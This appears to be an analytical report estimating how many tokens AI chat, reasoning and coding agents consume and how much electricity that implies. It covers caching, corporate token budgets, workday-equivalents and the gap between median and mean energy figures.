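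| One person's use in a day | Equivalent in simple text queries | Multiple of today's data-centre electricity per person |
|---|---|---|
| Four chat messages | 4 | 0.01 |
| An hour of reading short answers | 50 | 0.1 |
| Ten questions about a 100-page report, with caching | 175 | 0.3 |
| An hour of reading answers that needed reasoning | 850 | 1.6 |
| A background assistant doing one task an hour, day and night | 2,400 | 4.5 |
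| An hour of video made for one viewer | 36,000 | 68 |

Ordinary text and voice chat could not strain a power system even if everyone in the world used them. Reasoning and long documents could add a noticeable load, but only if people used them for much longer each day than they use chatbots now. Background assistants and personal video could add a significant load at levels of use that are easy to imagine. A billion assistants working at the rate in the table would draw 30 gigawatts, more than half of what all data centres drew in 2025. The tenfold gain in efficiency that Meta expects would cut this to 3 gigawatts, but it would return to 30 if owners or companies responded by giving the assistants ten times as much work.

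## Tokens per worker and per agent

Agents at work already use about as many tokens as background assistants might one day use at home. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze et al., 2026) analyses ten weeks of one software engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On an average working day, the engineer typed about 20 prompts, which led to about 75 model calls and 20 million tokens, of which only 72,000 were output. That daily total is 170 to 370 times the world average per person.

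### Why an agent uses so many tokens

An agent's software re-sends the task's history with every call because the model has no memory between calls. The first call contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model outputs an action to take, such as opening a file. The software carries it out, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished.

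*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) measured how many tokens agents use by running eight models on 500 real software problems. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens per problem as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single question that needed reasoning. Input tokens accounted for most of the difference.

Suppose a task takes 50 calls to the model, and the first call sends 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and files. In each call the model writes 500 tokens and the tool result adds 2,000, so the context grows by 2,500 tokens per call. If the cache works perfectly, only the tokens added since the previous call are uncached input.

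| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Call 25 | 2,500 | 77,500 | 500 |
| Call 50 | 2,500 | 140,000 | 500 |
| All 50 calls | 142,500 | 3,920,000 | 25,000 |
| Share of total | 3.5% | 95.9% | 0.6% |

The task uses 4.1 million tokens, although the full history at the end is only 143,000 tokens long. For any number of calls *n*, the total is:

tokens = 20,000*n* + 1,250*n*(*n* − 1) + 500*n*

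The middle term comes from re-reading and grows with the square of the number of calls, as in a long chat. Doubling the calls from 50 to 100 multiplies the total by 3.5.

Real agents have a similar mix of tokens. In the engineer's ten weeks, 94.8% of the tokens were cached input, 4.9% were fresh input and 0.4% were output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents repairing bugs, found that cached tokens made up 96% of input. Contexts can also be longer than in the example. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded Claude Code sessions to test chips. The median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens.

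This is partly because people keep one session open for many tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the context grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task, so most tasks started with a long history from earlier ones. Even when the engineer only asked the agent to explain something, which it usually did without tools, the median request took 182,000 tokens.

Caches also expire. Bai and colleagues based their cache prices on a five-minute lifetime. If the engineer in the example paused for longer than that before call 40, the model would have to process 115,000 cached tokens again, which would nearly double the fresh input for the whole task.

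### Retries, checks and parallel agents

Calls added late in a task use the most tokens because the context is longest then. If the tests fail after call 50 and the agent needs 25 more calls to fix its mistake, the total more than doubles, from 4.1 million tokens to 8.5 million.

Agents use a large share of their calls to check their work. In the runs that Bai and colleagues broke down by phase, the agent used 30% of its calls to explore the code, 34% to fix it and 26% for testing, final checks and tidying up. Some systems check every step. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI agents, describes one called Triframe, in which an adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The system then takes only the best-rated action. With one adviser, three proposers and two raters, each action would take six calls.

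Agents can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which work in parallel, each with its own context. This adds calls, but it can use fewer tokens than doing the same work in one long thread. Under the example's assumptions, three subagents making 20 calls each would use 2.7 million tokens, while 60 calls in a single thread would use 5.7 million. Subagents' tokens are easy to undercount. The main log of the engineer's sessions recorded only the last call each subagent made, which understated their tokens tenfold.

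Token use also varies by chance. Bai and colleagues found that two runs of the same problem could differ up to thirtyfold, though the highest of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the lowest. Accuracy rose a little from the lowest-token run to the next and then levelled off. In the highest-token runs, the agents repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files. They also used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, probably because they could not detect when further attempts were futile. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may waste fewer tokens.

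### What the heaviest users consume

Meta's employees averaged 23.5 million tokens each per calendar day in early 2026, or 34 million per working day. If Meta's agents resemble the ones above, most of those tokens must have been input. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, the top user consumed 281 billion tokens, about 400 times the average.

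SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, uses far more. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that the firm uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, with some people above 100 billion. It also reports that the firm's agents' tokens cost an average of $0.99 per million with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model. This average is below the list prices of $5 per million for fresh input and $25 for output because more than 90% of the input comes from the cache, at $0.50 per million.

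*TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) gives spending figures from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, and from Anthropic's documentation. The table converts this spending to tokens at the price above, $0.99 per million, assuming 21 working days a month. It also includes the firms whose tokens have been counted.

| Group | Reported figure | Tokens per person per working day |
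|---|---|---|
| Median company using Ramp | $136 a year per employee | 0.5 million |
| Average developer using Claude Code | $150–250 a month | 7–12 million |
| Engineer studied by Vartziotis and colleagues | 0.99 billion tokens in ten weeks | 20 million |
| Company at Ramp's 90th percentile | $7,300 a year per employee | 29 million |
| Meta, all employees | 60 trillion tokens in 30 days | 34 million |
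| SemiAnalysis, all employees | 5 billion tokens a month per employee | 240 million |
| Company at Ramp's 99th percentile | $90,000 a year per employee | 360 million |

The converted figures are rough and depend heavily on the assumed price. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* valued Meta's 60 trillion tokens at $900 million, or $15 per million, which is what Anthropic used to charge for fresh input to its largest model. At $0.99 per million, they would cost about $60 million. Even so, no plausible correction would close the gap between the median company and the heaviest users. Ramp's customers are also more inclined to use technology than most firms, so the typical company probably uses even fewer tokens than the first row shows.

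Some of the heaviest use was waste. Huang and colleagues report that Meta employees had agents do research for hours just to climb the leaderboard. A colleague had built the leaderboard, and it came down two days after the press reported on it. Engineers told The Pragmatic Engineer that many of their colleagues ran an agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little result. Amazon said token use would not count in performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reports that some employees felt pressure to use the tools anyway. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of Meta's total was waste, so its average is a poor measure of what the staff needed.

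### Spending limits

By the summer, many companies had switched from encouraging token use to limiting it. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Meta, Uber and AT&T among those capping use. Uber used up its annual budget for coding agents in four months, then set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee, with exceptions on request. Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies and found that most had a hard cap. Caps ranged from $250 a month at an aerospace manufacturer to around $2,000 at the software companies Workday and Stripe, though senior staff elsewhere could get tens of thousands.

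Apple's allowance of $300 a day was one of the most generous. In November 2026, Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Apple had cut the limit to $200 a day for some engineers and was considering $100, while some teams had only $25. At $0.99 per million tokens, $200 would still buy about 200 million tokens a day.

Token use can rise even when budgets fall. Apple is encouraging staff to use cheaper models, and a travel company that Huang and colleagues interviewed made a cheaper Claude model the default. A team that switches to a model at a fifth of the price per token can halve its spending and still use 2.5 times as many tokens.

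At many of the companies in the interviews, most employees came nowhere near their caps. Some Microsoft workers spent between $10,000 and $28,000 a month, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use*, but the median was about $300, and that figure covered only a small share of the workforce. A lack of uses, skill or access therefore holds back the typical employee today, and the budget rarely does. The minority who reach their caps want more tokens than their employers will pay for.

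### If every software engineer used AI this heavily

Epoch AI extended the figures from Meta and Apple to all software engineers. It assumed that there are 30 million worldwide (estimates run from 20 million to 50 million) and that 47% of them use AI every day, the share reported in a 2025 Stack Overflow survey. If those 14 million people used as many tokens as Meta's employees do or as Apple allowed, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second in total.

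Both ends of the range are based on 25 input tokens per output token. For Meta, this gives about a million output tokens per employee per day. For the upper end, Epoch AI assumed that 80% of input was cached and that every engineer spent the full $300 a day on Kimi K2.6, which is cheap enough for that amount to buy 25 million output tokens. The same money would buy only 5 million from Opus 4.7, which would lower the top of the range to about 800 million per second.

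The ratio is probably much too low for agents. It was about 270 to 1 in the engineer's sessions and 300 to 1 in SemiAnalysis's use of Claude Code. At 300 to 1, a Meta employee would generate about 80,000 output tokens a day, and the lower end of Epoch AI's range would drop from 200 million per second to about 13 million. The workload would not shrink in proportion, because each output token takes more computation when the context is long. But the original range is probably too high to compare with the number of output tokens that chips can generate at very long contexts, as Epoch AI does when it warns that today's hardware would struggle.

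Tokens processed are a safer basis because they do not depend on the ratio. Fourteen million engineers at Meta's average would process 330 trillion tokens a day, about three-quarters of the world total in early 2026. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. It assumes that engineers everywhere have employers as willing to pay as Meta, and it includes Meta's wasteful use as well as its useful work. On the other hand, Meta's average includes people who are not engineers and probably use less, and the share of engineers using AI daily must have risen since the survey.

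### Tokens per workday

Engineers are a small part of the workforce. Estimating what AI might use if it also did other people's work requires the number of tokens in a workday-equivalent. A workday-equivalent is the AI work that replaces or matches eight hours of a person's work.

The best evidence from a real business comes from SemiAnalysis, whose analysts use agents to build financial models, turn spreadsheets into dashboards and study company earnings. Nishball and colleagues compare the cost of the tokens for several such tasks with the cost of the human labour they would have required. The examples imply roughly $7 to $30 of tokens for work that would have taken an analyst eight hours, or 7–30 million tokens at the firm's average price. The middle of this range, 15 million tokens, equals the daily use of 125 to 280 people at the world average.

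The firm chose the examples itself, and the human hours are estimates of how long the work would have taken. Its total token use is another reason for doubt. An average employee uses 240 million tokens each working day, which at 7–30 million tokens per workday-equivalent should do the work of 8 to 34 people. It is hard to believe that a research firm's useful output has risen that much. More likely, many of the tokens go to failed attempts, routine checks or work the firm would never have paid a person to do, and the examples are among the more efficient uses.

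METR's tests seem to imply a much higher number. METR allowed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, up to 32 million tokens per attempt at each task. The model's "50% time horizon" was 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed half the time at tasks that would take a human expert that long. Scaling the token budget from that time horizon to eight hours of human work gives about 95 million tokens.

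But the agent did not need its full budget. METR found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, which would imply about 15 million for eight hours, the middle of SemiAnalysis's range. Dividing the budget by the time horizon still overstates the tokens per hour, because the budget has to cover the longest tasks the agent completes, which take a person much longer than the time horizon. The testing software also used more tokens per action than usual with this model. In a separate test with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, METR raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the result barely changed.

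The two sources therefore agree better than the headline budget suggests, but on fairly short tasks. Neither measured an agent that reliably completes a difficult day-long task. Models have since advanced a long way, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Token counts for tasks of that length would test the estimate better than anything from 2025.

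### Attempts and accepted results

An agent's first attempt at a task may not be good enough for an employer to accept. If half of all attempts succeed, an agent that uses 15 million tokens per attempt uses an average of 30 million per accepted result. This assumes that failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones, though they often use more.

Repeated attempts help less than this simple division implies, because agents tend to fail on the same tasks each time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a company gave such an agent up to four attempts at each task, and each attempt at a task in the mixed third had a one-half chance of success, the company would pay for about 3.5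 attempts per accepted result. With a single attempt at each task, it would pay for two per accepted result but get fewer tasks done.

The company also has to tell which results are good. Software often comes with automatic tests, but METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The company could therefore use several times as many tokens per accepted result as per attempt, even where benchmark scores are high.

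Most real use today is assistance, so token use should be compared with how much more people get done. The engineer who used 20 million tokens a day was also working, so only the added output should be counted. Each extra workday of output took 20 million tokens if the agent doubled the engineer's output, or 80 million if it raised output by a quarter.

### Whether coding is typical

Huang and colleagues estimate that coding brings in more than 70% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so most of the evidence on agents comes from one kind of work. SemiAnalysis shows that agents can do some other office tasks for a similar number of tokens. Budgets outside engineering are often smaller. Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) reports that Salesforce gives sales, customer success and services staff $100 to $1,000 a month for tokens, depending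 on their role, and that a pilot team spent less than its budget. At SemiAnalysis's price, $1,000 a month would buy about 48 million tokens per working day. But spending may be low only because agents cannot yet do much of a salesperson's job, in which case it does not show how many tokens the whole job would need.

Token use may depend less on the subject of the work than on its length. In the engineer's sessions, the number of calls, the task's position in the session and the choice of model together explained 89% of the variation in tokens per task, while the type of task alone explained 6%. But these tasks all came from one person's software and research projects, and they differed less from each other than programming does from negotiating a contract. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and agents do worse on messy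 tasks that involve other people and have no clear test of success.

### Whether AI work comes in human-sized pieces

Human hours are also a poor guide to the tokens an individual task will take. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each software problem would take a person, and found only a modest correlation (0.32, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). About 7% of the problems that experts rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Errors in estimating tokens from hours may average out over thousands of tasks, but only if the mix of tasks stays the same.

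How a day's work is divided matters even more. If the 50-call task in the example replaced an hour of human work, eight such tasks would use 33 million tokens. If the agent did all eight hours as one task, with 400 calls in a single growing context, it would use 208 million. In practice, the software would summarise the history before it became that long. Keeping the average context to 150,000 tokens would reduce the total to about 60 million, but might lose important details.

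METR makes the related point that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a 1,000-hour task. Much of what people do in a day may divide in the same way. But some work is hard to split because each step depends on what came before, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals another fault.

METR bases its benchmark hours on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who knew the project well would finish sooner, so an agent that matches eight hours of the newcomer's work might replace only a few hours of an experienced employee's. That would raise the number of tokens per real workday.

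Some AI work does not replace human labour. Nishball and colleagues say that some of their agents' tasks would previously have been impossible for the firm. Companies could run agents to test every line of old software or examine every invoice, work that nobody would pay a person to do. The number of workers therefore does not limit how many workday-equivalents companies might want. Workday-equivalents are useful for estimating what replacing human labour would take, but estimates of demand based on them could be far too low if most agents end up doing new kinds of work.

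### What could change the estimate tenfold

Re-reading grows with the square of the number of calls, so modest changes in how agents work can have a large effect on token use. Compared with the agent in the 50-call example, one that finished in 12 calls would use a tenth as many tokens, and one that needed 173 calls would use ten times as many.

Better models could do the same work with fewer tokens. METR reports that agents already take fewer actions than people on tasks the agents complete, since they often write code correctly the first time and look up less. SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task matters more than cost per token, since Anthropic's Mythos model costs five times as much per token as Opus but can solve the same problem with fewer tokens. Starting each task with a clean context, or giving separable parts to subagents, would also reduce token use. Together these changes could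 plausibly reduce a workday-equivalent from 15 million tokens to 1 or 2 million for routine work.

It could as easily rise to 150 million. If an agent made three parallel attempts at every task and kept the best, but only 30% of the results it kept were acceptable, it would use ten times as many tokens per accepted result as an agent whose first attempt always succeeded. Difficult tasks that need a long, unbroken context could use as many even without failures. Whether companies would pay for this depends on what the result is worth. At $0.99 per million tokens, 150 million would cost about $150, which is less than a day's pay for most professionals in rich countries but far more than a day's pay in most of the world.

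## How much electricity a token or a task takes

Converting token counts into electricity use requires knowing the energy per token, which no AI company has published. Estimates differ widely even for the simplest task, a short chat answer. In TokWatt, Bahi collected 33 estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment, and they still range from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours, a factor of 100. The lowest is for an open model with eight billion weights, and the highest is a 2023 estimate for ChatGPT based on early analyst assumptions. The five estimates for the default models of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large service of that kind, range only from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in what people count and what the model is doing.

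### What a measurement counts

The most complete measurement comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power drawn by the machines behind the Gemini app, including those running small helper models that route and rank requests. They then divided the energy by the number of prompts. In May 2025, the median text prompt took 0.24 watt-hours:

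| Part of the system | Watt-hours per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy hours and breakdowns | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other building overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The total leaves out training, users' devices and the networks that connect users to the data centre.

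Elsworth and colleagues also give a figure of 0.10 watt-hours, which counts only the active chips in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. They chose these data centres to imitate a benchmark, which usually runs on a fully loaded machine. Including the less efficient data centres raises the figure 1.4-fold, to the 0.14 watt-hours in the table, and counting the whole system raises it another 1.7-fold.

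How busy the machines are can matter far more than this. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, which the journal *Joule* published in its final form in 2026, calculate energy from the speed of a server:

watt-hours per answer = PUE × server power (kilowatts) × output tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)

For models with more than 200 billion weights, the median result is 0.31 watt-hours for an answer of about 300 tokens. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 7.1 kilowatts when busy. At a PUE of 1.13, it would need to generate about 2,200 tokens a second across all users in the batch to use 0.31 watt-hours per answer. If it served one user at 50 tokens a second and drew the same power, the answer would take 13 watt-hours. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because a server with one user draws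 less power.

Some public benchmarks run one request at a time. One, AI Energy Score, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights used 1.01 watt-hours per answer, whereas Oviedo and colleagues calculate 0.09 for the same model on a busy server. They conclude that estimates based on single requests overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which benefits from low figures, but two independent tests of the same model under more realistic loads support their conclusion, finding 0.04 and 0.05 watt-hours per answer. However, such tests usually count only the electricity used by the chips.

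### What the model is doing

Bahi's TokWatt, published in October 2026, contains 134 estimates of electricity use from 13 sources. It records whether each estimate counts the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines, building overhead and the manufacture of the hardware. Nearly all count the chips, but only Google's full measurement counts all of the idle machines.

Bahi adjusts the estimates so that they all include server and building overhead but exclude idle machines and manufacturing. He multiplies estimates that cover only the chips by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to its figure for chips, and those that cover the server but not the building by 1.13. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, 22 needed either adjustment. For each task, he then selects comparable estimates and uses their median as the reference value.

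The factor of 1.72 is slightly too high because Google's full figure includes the idle machines that Bahi means to leave out. Without them, the factor would be about 1.57. The error makes little difference, since he applies the factor to only three estimates. More importantly, the method cannot correct for how busy the machines were. It converts Google's figure of 0.10 watt-hours to 0.17 instead of 0.24.

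| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Sources behind the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 5 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 2 |
| Question about a document of 10,000 tokens | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 2 |
| Question about an input of 100,000 tokens | 40 | none given | 1 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 2 |
| One task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |
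| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 2 |

There is much less evidence for the larger tasks. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning value come from one modelling study, although the value is close to Oviedo and colleagues' median of 3.9 watt-hours for answers of about 5,000 tokens. The video value is the median of three estimates for open models, and no company has published measurements for a leading commercial model. At 124 watt-hours, a clip would take as much energy as 360 short answers. The earlier estimate for personal video assumed 100 watt-hours, so an hour of clips made for one viewer could take well over 11 kilowatt-hours.

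The agent values come from the logs of two people. Couch (2026) analysed his own Claude Code sessions in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*. His median session had 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens, which he estimated took 41 watt-hours. Zeke Hausfather did the same for eight weeks of his work in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). His 1,138 prompts led to about 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, which he estimated took 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330. That is about 150 watt-hours per prompt, which Bahi uses as the value for a delegated task.

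Hausfather's median session took about 600 watt-hours, 15 times as much as Couch's, because he had his agents do far more in each session. It used about 17 times as many tokens, so the estimates per token are close, at 69 watt-hours per million tokens for Couch and about 60 for Hausfather. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither man could measure energy and both relied on similar assumptions about cached tokens.

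### From tasks to tokens

Couch derived his factors from estimates that Epoch AI had made for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A request with about 530 output tokens took 0.3 watt-hours with a very short input, 2.5 with 10,000 input tokens and 40 with 100,000. To divide the energy between input and output, he assumed that it was proportional to Anthropic's prices. An output token costs five times as much as a fresh input token, and a cached token costs a tenth as much. For the longest request, the energy per million fresh input tokens is therefore:

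40 ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) ≈ 390 watt-hours

The numbers in brackets are the input and output in millions of tokens. Multiplying 390 by five gives 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, and dividing 390 by ten gives 39 watt-hours per million cached tokens.

Both steps are uncertain. Prices reflect business strategy as well as cost, and Couch said of his factors for cached tokens, "I have no idea if these are reasonable guesses." The result also depends on the length of the request he started from. Starting from the 10,000-token request would have given about 200 watt-hours per million fresh input tokens and 990 per million output tokens. He used the longest request because his own sessions often approached the model's context limit, and he describes his estimates as pessimistic.

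With these factors, the blended energy per token depends strongly on caching. In the engineer's sessions that Vartziotis and colleagues analysed, about 95% of tokens were cached, a mix typical of agents. A million tokens in that mix would take 64 watt-hours: 37 for cached input, 19 for fresh input and 8 for output. The table compares this with two workloads that use the cache less.

| Workload | Cached input | Fresh input | Output | Wh per million tokens |
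|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fresh input tokens per output token | 0% | 89% | 11% | 560 |
| Model call with 80% of its input cached | 77% | 19% | 4% | 180 |
| The engineer's agent sessions | 95% | 5% | 0.4% | 64 |

At 64 watt-hours per million tokens, the engineer's 20 million tokens a day would take 1.3 kilowatt-hours, the same as Couch's estimate for his own median day. Couch compares that to running a dishwasher once more. A workday-equivalent of 15 million tokens would take about 1 kilowatt-hour, or about 2 kilowatt-hours per accepted result if half of the attempts failed.

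These figures leave out some of the electricity that agents use. Mytton notes in *Energy use of AI inference* that agents also use ordinary processors to run code, search and coordinate their steps. He argues that energy per completed task is becoming a more useful measure than energy per prompt, because one prompt can now start a long series of steps.

The world average is harder to convert to power, because nobody has published its mix of fresh input, cached input and output tokens. At 54,000 tokens per person per day, the world's AI use would draw 1.2 gigawatts if it all resembled the engineer's, but 10.5 gigawatts with eight fresh input tokens for every output token and no caching. The 3.4 gigawatts calculated earlier lies between these two figures.

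For agents, the greatest uncertainty is the energy per cached token. Hausfather's bounds are 1% and 25% of the energy for a fresh input token, which would put the engineer's blended figure between 31 and 119 watt-hours per million tokens.

Applying one energy figure to all tokens can produce much larger errors. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies calculating their emissions, uses 800 watt-hours per million tokens before building overhead. It applies this figure to both input and output and describes it as a conservative middle value. At that rate, Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens would take about 2,600 kilowatt-hours, 15 times his estimate, because 96% of his tokens were cached. Including building overhead, using the framework's PUE of 1.45, a US average, would raise the result to about 3,700 kilowatt-hours.

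### A check against the hardware

Dividing the power of a rack of chips by its speed gives a separate estimate of energy per token that does not depend on prices. Epoch AI adjusted its idealised calculation to match real tests and found that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could generate about 400,000 output tokens a second. This assumes the rack runs Kimi K2.6 and each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The rack has a rated power of about 120 kilowatts, so each output token takes about 0.3 joules, or 83 watt-hours per million output tokens. That includes the energy to process the eight input tokens that go with each output token.

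Longer inputs raise this figure steeply. The table scales it for each input length using Epoch AI's estimates of how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could generate at that length.

| Input and output tokens per request | Wh per request | Wh per million output tokens | Wh per million tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 0.08 | 83 | 9 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 0.28 | 280 | 11 |
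| 128,000 and 1,000 | 3.3 | 3,300 | 26 |

Longer requests use more energy mostly because they have more tokens to process, but the energy per token also rises. During prefill, the model compares each token with all those before it, so the work of making these comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. The KV cache, which the chips read for each output token, also grows with context. In Kimi K2.6, it grows from about 0.28 gigabytes at 8,500 tokens to about 4 gigabytes at 128,000.

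For the shortest request in the table, Couch's factors give about 5,100 watt-hours per million output tokens, 60 times the hardware figure. This is partly because he derived the factors from a much longer request. The factors he derived from 10,000 input tokens would give 2,600 watt-hours, about 30 times the hardware figure.

The hardware figure is also too low for a real service. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking, and building overhead adds about another 13%. Leading commercial models are probably also larger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI notes that the price per output token of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6, and guesses that half of GPT-5.5's price is profit while Kimi K2.6 sells near cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run. If it also uses nearly four times as much energy, the hardware figure for the shortest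 request rises to about 460 watt-hours per million output tokens, and the gap narrows to between 6 and 11 times.

The longest request is a better comparison for agents. With the same corrections, the hardware figure becomes about 18,500 watt-hours per million output tokens, while Couch's factors give 52,000, nearly three times as much. The remaining difference could easily come from improvements since GPT-4o, which Epoch AI assumed was running on older H100 chips. If Couch's factors overstate the engineer's mix by the same amount, a new rack running at full load would need a little over 20 watt-hours per million tokens instead of 64.

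An estimate of Anthropic's total power use for inference supports the higher figure. Couch's use came to about 75 watt-hours per dollar at Anthropic's prices. At that rate, the company's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion would imply an average draw of 85 megawatts. Josh You, who made the Epoch AI estimates that Couch used, put Anthropic's power for inference at more than 80 megawatts. This is only a loose check, because the 80-megawatt figure is a lower bound and subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than customers who pay by the token. But it suggests that Couch's factors were not much too high for the mix of machines in use at the start of 2026, which included older chips and idle capacity. A blended figure of 64 watt-hours per million tokens is therefore reasonable for agents at that time, but probably too high for those running on the newest hardware.

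### Typical requests and total electricity

Even an accurate figure for a typical request can give the wrong total. Suppose nine requests take 0.3 watt-hours each and a tenth request takes 5. The total is 7.7 watt-hours and the mean is 0.77. The median is 0.3, and multiplying it by ten gives only 3 watt-hours, because the median does not depend on how much energy the largest request takes.

To calculate Google's median figure, Elsworth and colleagues ranked Gemini's models by their average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt and reported that model's average. They rejected the overall mean because a few prompts that use many tokens or run on little-used models would distort it. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user's prompt, but calculating a data centre's load requires the mean, which they do not report.

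Even in ordinary chat, multiplying the median electricity per query by the number of queries can understate the total. At Oviedo and colleagues' median of 0.31 watt-hours, a billion queries would take 0.31 gigawatt-hours, or 0.41 with the extra 31% for running a large fleet. Their simulation gives 0.73 gigawatt-hours because some answers are much longer than the median. If one query in ten needs long reasoning, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and those queries use about 60% of it.

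*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, SULLEE. Published in November 2026, SULLEE simulates six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving. It draws input and output lengths at random, then calculates how long a server would take to process them. Because the leading companies keep their designs secret, Garland and Heneghan based the simulated language models on four large open ones. In 12 of 13 tests that they had not used to tune SULLEE, its predicted speed was within a factor of two of the measured speed.

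The median simulated request took 0.297 watt-hours, close to the published figures for Google and OpenAI, but the mean was 0.797. General chat averaged 0.26 watt-hours per request, reasoning 1.6 and deep problem solving 5.5. The 10% of requests that took the most electricity accounted for 58% of the total, and the top 1% accounted for 23%. These shares depend on the mix of requests, which Garland and Heneghan chose for illustration and did not measure.

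They then applied the model to Australian universities. For one with 20,000 students, they estimated 17 million visible prompts and 17.3 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2026. Multiplying the prompts by the median gives 5.1 megawatt-hours, which is too low by a factor of 3.4. In their scenario for 2030, in which agents do much more of the work, the same method gives a result that is too low by a factor of 15. The table gives a factor for each cause of the error, and these multiply to give the total.

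| Cause of the error | 2026, observed use | 2026, with university support | 2030, high integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean exceeds the median | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Each visible prompt leads to more than one model call | 1.13 | 1.38 | 2.17 |
| The calls take more energy than the average simulated request | 1.12 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Total understatement | 3.4 | 5.7 | 15 |

Using the median is the largest single cause of the error in 2026. In the 2030 scenario, extra model calls and longer contexts together cause more of the error than the median does, and agents' share of the electricity rises from 8% to 78%. An institution that used the mean instead of the median but still counted only visible prompts would then underestimate its electricity use more than fivefold. The scenario is a stress test, not a forecast. It assumes energy efficiency stays at today's level, and no university data support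 its assumptions about agents.

Those assumptions are low compared with what heavy users already do. The 2030 total is 14 kilowatt-hours per student per year, which Couch would use in 11 typical days of coding. Each of Hausfather's prompts led to about 12 model calls, compared with about two in the scenario. At 0.3 watt-hours per prompt, his eight weeks of work would have taken 0.34 kilowatt-hours, one five-hundredth of his estimate.

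## Falling energy per task and rising use

Estimates of energy per task go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by Google's median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies a median of about 8 watt-hours a year earlier. Google's total electricity use still rose, from 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to Joshi's *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (2026). Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* (2026) puts the increase at 37%, after 27% the year before.

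### Three meanings of efficiency

Forecasts often confuse three quantities. The first is energy per token on a fixed model, which falls when the model runs on better chips or software. The second is energy for a fixed level of capability, which is the least energy any available model needs to reach a standard such as a test score. The third is energy per token served, which is the average over everything people run on the models they now use.

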